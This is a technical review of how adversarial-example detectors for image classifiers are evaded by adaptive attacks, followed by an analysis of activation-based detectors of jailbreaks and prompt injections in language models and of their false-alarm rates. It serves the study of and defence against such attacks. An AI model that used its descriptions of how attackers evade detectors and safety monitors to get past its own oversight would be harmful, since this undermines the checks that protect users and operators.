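Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who makes the adversarial distribution resemble the clean one must also do less damage. Kaya and colleagues measured such a trade-off, but it was mild. With 300 images per test, SAMMD detected 20 percent of batches when every image fooled the classifier, 6 percent when 97 percent of images did, and 0.3 percent when 58 percent did. An attacker can bring the detection rate close to the false-alarm rate and still fool the classifier on almost every image, because MMD can be small even when the two distributions differ greatly.

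Larger samples make the attack easier to detect. SAMMD detected 78 percent of batches when it had 2,000 adversarial images, half for tuning its kernel and half for the test. The best single layer detected 27 percent with 1,000 images and had a false-alarm rate of about 8 percent. Perfect detection of ordinary attacks required 50 images. An alarm that becomes likely only after 2,000 successful attacks comes too late to prevent most of the harm, although it could still help limit a long campaign.

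The attacker's knowledge of the network matters much more here than it did for the detectors of 2017. When Kaya and colleagues prepared images on one network and sent them to another, only 24 to 46 percent fooled the new classifier. Testing the best layer detected 84 to 99 percent of batches of 100 images, but only 19 to 60 percent of batches of 50, compared with 99 or 100 percent for PGD at that size. So a batch test on a private network seems to offer some protection, at least against attackers who can't obtain a close copy.

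A classifier trained to resist adversarial examples also made the attack harder. At a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), only 42 percent of the images fooled the classifier, and SAMMD detected 37 percent of the 300-image batches. At 0.07, 82 percent of the images fooled it, and SAMMD detected 46 percent of the batches. These results are much better for the defender than those with an ordinary classifier, but SAMMD still detected far fewer batches than it did with PGD on the same network, where it detected all of them.

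### Other detectors that the same attack evades

Kaya and colleagues also ran their attack against four single-input detectors without adapting it to any of them. They report a partial AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates below 20 percent and equals 0.5 for guessing. Between PGD and their attack, it fell from 0.75 to 0.53 for the density score and from 0.71 to 0.65 for the log-odds test. For JTLA, which combines evidence from every layer, it fell from 0.62 to 0.60. This small drop doesn't show that JTLA is robust, because it was already weak against PGD in this experiment.

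Tests for changes in data also failed under attack. One detector was tested on a change from photographs of the Boeing 737 to photographs of the Boeing 747. Before the attack, it detected the change every time with 100 images, but after the attack it never did, even with 300. Another detector, tested on snow in Tiny-ImageNet photographs, had the same result.

The last target was ReAct, an OOD detector that limits unusually high activations before it scores an image. At a 95 percent detection rate, it had a false-alarm rate of 19 percent when separating SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. After an attack with a budget of only 0.01, that rate was 95 percent, the same as guessing. These attacks were presumably easier because they didn't have to change any label. If anyone has a reason to tamper with the data, an operator who relies on a shift detector to decide when to retrain a model should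 therefore not assume that the data is unchanged because the detector raises no alarm.

### USAD's adaptive tests

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD against attackers who know the classifier and the detector. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-18 classifier. Each row names the statistic the attacker tried to evade.

| Statistic | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 50 queries |
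|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD (spread of the activations) | 19% | 33% | 42% | 61% |
| PCD (response to noise) | 39% | 71% | 77% | 91% |
| USAD (both) | 82% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

VD's performance drops the most. It detected every batch of ten ordinary PGD images, but it loses nearly all of its advantage over other tests once the attacker tries to control the spread. PCD's performance drops much less, and Zhou and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily make an image insensitive to noise while still fooling the classifier. But the log-odds test relied on a similar idea, and Hosseini and colleagues found images that fooled the classifier and were barely sensitive to noise.

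USAD's figures are surprisingly good given the other two rows. With 20 queries, an attacker can reduce the detection rate to 33 percent for VD alone and 71 percent for PCD alone, but attacks on USAD, which combines them, almost never escape detection. Perhaps reducing one statistic raises the other. But an attack that handles the combined statistic badly would produce the same numbers. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout had a similar problem.

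There are good reasons to suspect that Zhou and colleagues' attack was weak. Their paper gives five optimisation steps for its iterative attacks, while Kaya and colleagues used 200 steps and about twice the budget. A larger budget can only help an adaptive attacker, who doesn't have to use all of it, even though it usually makes an ordinary attack easier to detect. Zhou and colleagues also say they follow the strategy Gao and colleagues used to test SAMMD, which passed that test but detected about 1 percent of batches under a stronger one.

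An appendix of the same paper describes a harder test, using an adaptive version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with 200 steps. USAD detected 44.8 percent of batches of 50, and PCD 41.5 percent. This is far below the 100 percent with 30 queries, and is probably a better guide to how USAD would do against a determined attacker. However, the size of the changes also differed. The average L2 distance was 0.072, less than half of what Carlini and Wagner needed against an undefended network in 2017, and smaller changes are harder to detect.

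A detection rate of 44.8 percent is still useful against a sustained attack, because an attacker who keeps sending separate batches of 50 would set off an alarm after about 112 queries on average. In the same test, the single-input detector based on Perturbation Forgery caught none of the images, although it did very well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

Both tests come from USAD's developers, who have less reason than an outsider to keep improving an attack until it works. Running an attack like Kaya and colleagues' against VD and PCD, with a few hundred steps and a budget of 8/255, would be a much more informative test of USAD than another comparison on PGD.

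### Tramèr's theorem

A theoretical result partly explains why single-input detectors fail. Tramèr proved that a robust detector for changes of size ε can be turned into a robust classifier for changes of size ε/2. A detector is robust on a clean image x with true label y if the system accepts x and labels it y, and if, for every image within ε of x, it either answers y or raises an alarm.

The proof builds the new classifier from the old system. Suppose someone has moved x by at most ε/2 and sends the result, x̂:

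1. Search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
2. Call this image z, and give x̂ the label that the old classifier assigns to z.

The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but by the triangle inequality

‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So z is within ε of x, and the detector accepted it. By assumption, its label must then be y, so the new classifier classifies x̂ correctly.

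Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search about 10²⁹³¹ images if ε/2 is 4/255 and each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes in steps of 1/255. But the construction needs no extra training data, so a good detector trained on 50,000 images implies a robust classifier trained on the same images.

This makes the theorem a useful check on published claims. Suppose a paper reports a classifier with 94 percent accuracy and a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can evade on at most 5 percent of images. Even if these failures never overlap, at least 84 percent of images have none of them. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists that is right on at least 84 percent of images under any attack of up to 8/255. The best classifier trained on adversarial examples in Zhang and colleagues' comparison reached 63.4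 percent at that budget.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. This doesn't prove the claims false, because an impractically slow classifier could in principle be that robust. But it's much more likely that the developers had tested their detectors against weak attacks than that 12 papers had each solved a well-known open problem. The check applies only to claims about every attack within the budget, so it doesn't apply to a paper that claims only to detect 99 percent of PGD images.

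### Why the theorem doesn't cover batches

The search in the proof has to check each candidate image separately, but a batch test only accepts or rejects a whole group. If the defender adds one candidate to 49 clean images, the test will usually accept the batch whether or not the candidate is adversarial, so the defender learns almost nothing about the label.

A version of the argument works for whole batches, but its conclusion is weaker. Suppose a test accepts clean batches and flags every batch within ε of a clean one in which the classifier gets more than half of the images wrong. Given 50 attacked images, each moved by at most ε/2, one could search for a nearby batch that the test accepts and use the classifier's labels for that batch. At least half of these labels would be right. That accuracy is plausible for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so a claim of perfect batch detection at 4/255 doesn't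 fail the check the way the 12 single-input claims did.

Zhou and colleagues cite Tramèr's result as a reason to prefer batch tests, which detect adversarial examples more reliably but can't identify which images are adversarial. The theorem does leave room for a robust batch test, but it is no evidence that any particular one is robust, and Kaya and colleagues' attack shows that SAMMD isn't.

### Detectors with certified guarantees

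In the published version of the theorem, Tramèr also shows the converse, that a robust classifier for changes of size ε/2 yields a robust, though again inefficient, detector for changes of size ε. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it.

To see why this works, suppose the classifier labels a clean image x correctly, x passes the check, and x′ is an altered image within ε of x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. If x′ also passes, the halfway point must have the same label as both images, so the classifier labels x′ correctly too, whatever attack produced it.

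Checking every nearby image is impossible, but some classifiers come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that the label can't change within a certain distance. One standard method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies get this label, no change with an L2 length below

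σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. A detector built this way accepts an image if its certified distance is at least ε/2. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, p must be at least 84 percent. Because the defender can only estimate p, about 88 percent of 1,000 copies would have to agree for 99.9 percent confidence.

The guarantee has several costs:

- The detector flags every clean image without a large enough certificate. If only 70 percent of clean images pass, the false-alarm rate is 30 percent, and the guarantee doesn't protect the images that fail.
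- Each query needs a thousand or more passes through the network, compared with 200 for USAD.
- The certified distances are short. An attack that moves every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. To cover it with the same amount of noise, 99.97 percent of the copies would have to agree. More noise relaxes this requirement but makes the images harder to classify.

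## Do these tests work on the activations of language models?

Certified detectors need a limit on how far an attacker may move an input, and attacks on language models have no agreed limit. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training, for example by placing a forbidden request inside a role-play, and it can be hundreds of words longer than the request itself. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) contrasts these attacks, which exploit meaning, grammar and context, with the imperceptible changes typical of attacks on images.

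Tramèr's theorem therefore doesn't apply to text until someone chooses a distance between prompts. Larger changes to a prompt should make attacks easier to detect, but harmless prompts also vary widely. One user wants Python code, another wants a hotel review translated, and a new app can bring in thousands of similar prompts overnight.

The inputs a detector should flag are also less clear for language models than for images. A plain request for help with a crime is a clean input in the sense used for images, because nobody has altered it to mislead the model. Many developers want to flag such requests anyway, so their detection rates often cover both jailbreaks and undisguised harmful requests.

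### Which activations to compare

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer produces a list of activations, called a hidden state, for every token. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model that accepts text and images, has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states of 3,072 activations each. A detector has to reduce these hidden states to a form it can compare across prompts of different lengths.

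Many detectors keep only the final token's hidden state, which the model computes using all the earlier tokens. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens instead can cause far more false alarms. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tried both methods in a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (text or images that try to override the instructions of the application using the model). On two models, the detector flagged 83 and 86 percent of harmless texts when it used averages, compared with 0.5 and 6 percent when it used the final token.

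The order of the tokens may also matter. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) examines how uncertain a model's next-token predictions are at intermediate layers. Changes in this uncertainty from token to token carry more information about jailbreaks than its mean and variance over a prompt, which carry little. Kadali and Papalexakis keep the token positions by stacking hidden states into a three-way array of prompts, tokens and activations. They approximate the array as a sum of simple patterns and train a classifier on how strongly each pattern appears in each prompt.

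The best layers vary too. Azov and colleagues' selection procedure selected the first half of the layers in Google's Gemma 3 for text and the second half for images. In SmolVLM2, another small model, it selected the second half for text. The second-to-last layer was a reasonable default for image classifiers, but language models don't seem to have a comparable default.

### Testing prompts in batches

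*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, applies a two-sample test to the hidden states from a batch of incoming prompts. The reference set contains only attack-free prompts, so the defender doesn't need examples of jailbreaks. The test returns an anomaly score and identifies the activation features that account for it. One reason to test batches is that some jailbreaks evade even the strongest single-prompt detectors.

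On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, the test detected attacks "significantly better" than standard two-sample tests, according to the paper's abstract. But a statistically significant improvement can be small, and its practical value depends on what share of the inputs were attacks, because no test can do well when most batches contain no jailbreaks.

The test also showed that jailbreaks form two groups, direct prompts and "scaffolded" prompts, in nearly perpendicular directions in activation space. Scaffolded prompts presumably surround the request with a story or extra instructions. This result is evidence against the idea that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses.

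Jailbreaks are harder to detect with a test that compares averages when they form two groups that move the hidden state in perpendicular directions. If each jailbreak moves it the same distance and half go in each direction, the squared shift of the batch average is half what it would be if they all moved it in the same direction. The defender would then need about twice the effective sample size. A detector that looked in only one of the directions would miss the other group.

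The same two groups appear in harmless prompts, so scaffolding alone is not evidence of an attack. If the reference set contained mostly direct questions, prompts from a popular new role-playing app could set off a false alarm.

An adaptive test uses the queries to decide where to look. This makes calibration harder, because a flexible test will find some difference even between two clean samples. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, show how to allow for this. They developed their test, SPARKER, for uses such as scientific discovery and intrusion detection. It learns a function f that estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the density of queries and the density of reference inputs, and computes

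t = 2[Σⱼ f(yⱼ) − (m/n) Σᵢ (e^f(xᵢ) − 1)].

The test builds f from a few Gaussian kernels and adjusts their positions and heights to maximize t. Suppose a region of activation space contains 1 percent of clean prompts but 30 of 1,000 queries. If f is log 3 in that region and zero elsewhere, then t = 2(30 log 3 − 10 × 2) = 25.9. An operator can then read the prompts in that region to see what they have in common.

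Grosso and colleagues set the threshold by repeating the whole fitting procedure on many batches resampled from clean data, so the threshold accounts for the freedom to move the kernels. If a defender resamples the same reference set that the test uses for comparison, the batches will match it more closely than new clean prompts would. The threshold would then be too low, unless the reference set is much larger than a batch.

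### A detector fitted to safe examples

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) test one example at a time and fit their detector only to safe data. They read the hidden state at the last token of the model's response, so the detector runs after the model has answered. They also count a correctly refused jailbreak as safe, so the method detects unsafe exchanges more than attacks.

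Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of features, most of which are zero. Here there are 16,384 features, of which an input typically activates about 100. Similar inputs tend to activate the same ones, so the detector can ignore most of the list. The simpler of their two versions, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Compute the features for the safe examples. Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 for each model and used 80 percent of them for fitting.
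2. Divide the examples into 50 to 200 clusters with similar features.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model.
4. Score a new input by adding up the absolute differences between its kept features and the average for the nearest cluster.

The table compares FreqMask-KM with a Gaussian mixture (an older way to model the density of safe activations) and a linear probe trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples. Detection rates are averages over harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks from eight attack methods, measured at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The last column gives FreqMask-KM's false-alarm rate on two harmless datasets that were not in its safe data, at a threshold that flags 5 percent of familiar safe examples.

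| Model | AUROC, FreqMask-KM | Detection, FreqMask-KM | Detection, Gaussian mixture | Detection, trained probe | False alarms on new harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.76 | 29% | 34% | 88% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.91 | 68% | 66% | 96% | 73% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.94 | 46% | 38% | 91% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 43% | 64% | 96% | 83% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.90 | 54% | 73% | 95% | 12% |
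| Gemma 4 26B | 0.86 | 26% | 62% | 94% | 62% |

The AUROCs look much better than the detection rates. Even on LLaMA3, which has the highest AUROC, the detector misses more than half of the unsafe examples. The Gaussian mixture does better than FreqMask-KM on four of the six models. Chen and colleagues' other version, which learns separate features for each cluster, detects an average of 62 percent across the five larger models, about the same as the mixture's 61 percent. So detection from safe data alone works to some extent, but the evidence that it needs local sparsity is weak at this false-alarm rate.

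Even these results depend on some unsafe data, because Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and features by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. For Ministral, the AUROC was 0.91 with 50 clusters but 0.77 with either 25 or 100. A defender with only safe examples wouldn't know which number to pick.

The false alarms on new data are a more serious problem. One new dataset contains everyday descriptions for a model to complete, and the other contains ordinary requests for help. With about 41,000 held-out safe examples, sampling error is only about 0.1 percentage points at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which is too small to explain these false alarms.

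The false alarm rate also varies widely within familiar data. On LLaMA3, the common threshold flags none of the safe examples in 71 of 98 clusters, but more than half of the safe examples in seven others. If the clusters correspond to topics, some users would almost never get false alarms and others would get them often.

Chen and colleagues remove much of this false-alarm problem by rescaling the scores separately in each cluster. They fit the scales using 1 percent of the unsafe data and 1 percent of the new harmless data (roughly 3,100 and 540 examples). False alarms on the rest of the new harmless data then fall to 0.2 to 4.1 percent. The rescaling works because unsafe and new harmless examples mostly fall into different clusters. However, the labelled examples come from the same datasets as the test examples, so the result shows only that a defender can correct for a known benign shift,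 and a third harmless dataset might need its own labels.

In the same experiment, the original detector (before rescaling) caught between 0 and 30 percent of unsafe examples at the 5 percent threshold, compared with 26 to 68 percent in the table. Part of the gap may arise because the table gives the three kinds of unsafe content equal weight in its averages, while this experiment seems to pool all the examples.

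### Comparing a prompt with labelled attacks

Azov and colleagues' detector, SALLIE, compares each new input with a reference set of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the k reference examples whose final-token hidden states are most similar to the new input's and computes the fraction that are malicious. It averages these fractions over the layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold.

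Suppose k is 5 and the detector uses three layers. If 5, 4 and 3 of the nearest examples at those layers are malicious, the score is the average of the three fractions, (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8. The detector can compute this score before the model generates a response.

Azov and colleagues chose the settings that missed the fewest attacks on validation data while flagging at most 0.1 percent of harmless inputs. They then tested the detector on 600 harmless texts, 460 harmless images, 913 text attacks and 646 image attacks. The table shows 95 percent intervals for the false-alarm rate, calculated from their counts.

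| Model and input | False-alarm rate | Interval | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, text | 6.0% | 4–8% | 77% |
| Gemma 3, images | 0% | 0–0.8% | 71% |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.5% | 0.1–1.5% | 66% |
| Phi-3.5, images | 10.7% | 8–14% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.2% | 0–0.9% | 40% |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0% | 0–0.8% | 28% |

The false alarm rate, limited to 0.1 percent on the validation data, therefore rose to as much as 6 percent on new texts and 11 percent on new images. Chance can't explain the increase for images. The limit allowed one false alarm among 1,000 harmless validation images. If the test images came from the same distribution, the true rate of false alarms would be at most about 1.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, even after a correction for trying all 175 combinations of settings. The test images evidently came from a different distribution.

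More tuning also led to more false alarms on images. When Azov and colleagues used settings shared between models and tuned only the threshold for Phi-3.5, the detector flagged none of the harmless images and still caught 97.5 percent of the attacks. The full search may have overfitted the validation data because it tuned more settings.

The detector's results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. With Phi-3.5, the detector flagged 37 percent of the harmless images from one source and 5 percent from another. With Gemma 3, it caught 99 percent of one set of image injections and missed all 140 images in another. The intervals in the table don't cover this variation, because they describe only new inputs from the same mixture of sources.

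Some earlier detectors in the comparison had much higher false-alarm rates under the same 0.1 percent limit. One flagged 77 percent of harmless texts and another flagged all of them. The comparison is a little unfair to these two because Azov and colleagues fitted them on the same validation data they used to set the thresholds, which usually causes extra false alarms.

### Attack, topic or style?

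A jailbreak usually differs from an ordinary question in its topic, length and format as well as in its purpose. If a test set contains only ordinary questions and jailbreaks, a detector could score perfectly by responding to any of these differences.

Two more groups of prompts would help to show whether a detector responds to jailbreaks, dangerous topics or format: harmful requests in plain words, and harmless requests in the format of a jailbreak. A detector that responds to dangerous topics will flag the plain harmful requests, and one that responds to format will flag the harmless ones. A detector that responds only to jailbreaks should flag neither.

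Prompt format affects the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests. Some features changed in nearly every pair, which the paper attributes to shared templates or style. The proposed defence ignores those features because including them worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness. This is indirect evidence about detectors, but it suggests that the most consistent difference between jailbreaks and other prompts may be a poor basis for detection.

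A detector trained on one set of jailbreak templates can also do well by recognising those templates. *Alert* (2026) therefore separates tests that reuse the attack templates seen in training from tests that use new ones, and proposes a detector that trains on no attack templates.

Some of Azov and colleagues' results control for topic. Their text injections and 600 harmless texts come from the same three sources: yes-or-no questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. With Phi-3.5, the detector caught 80, 56 and 68 percent of the injections from these sources, respectively, and flagged at most 1 percent of the harmless texts from each. Topic alone can't explain that difference, but length might contribute, since adding an injection probably makes a text longer.

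The image results are less convincing. Azov and colleagues created one set of attacks by typing malicious prompts onto plain backgrounds, while the harmless images came from collections of questions about pictures. A detector could separate these by recognising typed text. Typing harmless instructions onto the same backgrounds would be a simple control for this.

Researchers can instead compare successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states to predict which of 10,800 attempts, made with 35 attack methods, would succeed. Both groups share the general jailbreak format, so a probe can't separate them by detecting that format. It might still identify the attack method and rely on how often that method works, so comparing successes and failures within each method would be a stricter test.

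Hoffend (2025) tries to keep the wording of harmless and harmful prompts nearly the same. For example, one harmless prompt asks how to make a device that produces a loud bang for a theatre production, and a matching prompt has harmful intent. If a detector separates pairs like this, it is less likely to be relying on vocabulary. Kadali and Papalexakis's plots show clear clusters of harmless and jailbreak prompts, but the clusters could be due to differences in purpose, topic or format.

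### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The theatre question is also the kind of prompt likely to cause false alarms. XSTest, a standard test set, contains 250 harmless prompts of this kind, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted hidden states from LLaMA 3.1 8B for harmless prompts and seven families of jailbreaks. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to three, so prompts that overlap in them may still be separable in the full activations. But a detector that uses only a few directions could easily confuse them.

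A detector with a low overall false-alarm rate can still wrongly flag many people who ask about sensitive subjects for ordinary reasons. Suppose 1 percent of harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, and a detector flags 20 percent of these and 0.1 percent of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is 0.3 percent, but two-thirds of the false alarms come from the prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Azov and colleagues included 250 look-alike prompts in their validation data, together with 14,042 exam questions. Their 0.1 percent limit allowed 14 false alarms in total. All 14 could have been on the look-alike prompts, which would be a false alarm rate of 5.6 percent on those prompts.

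Batch tests have a similar problem. Testing each account separately helps when attackers send many prompts from one account, but it also groups unusual but harmless prompts together. A pharmacist's account might contain almost only questions about dangerous doses, and a test that compares it with general traffic would flag it repeatedly.

Giving look-alike prompts their own threshold is harder than giving one to each camera, because the defender usually knows which camera took an image but has to infer from the prompt itself whether it only looks harmful. The defender can still measure the false-alarm rate on these prompts separately, but XSTest has too few of them. If a detector flagged none of XSTest's 250 look-alike prompts, its true false-alarm rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is 12 times Azov and colleagues' limit.
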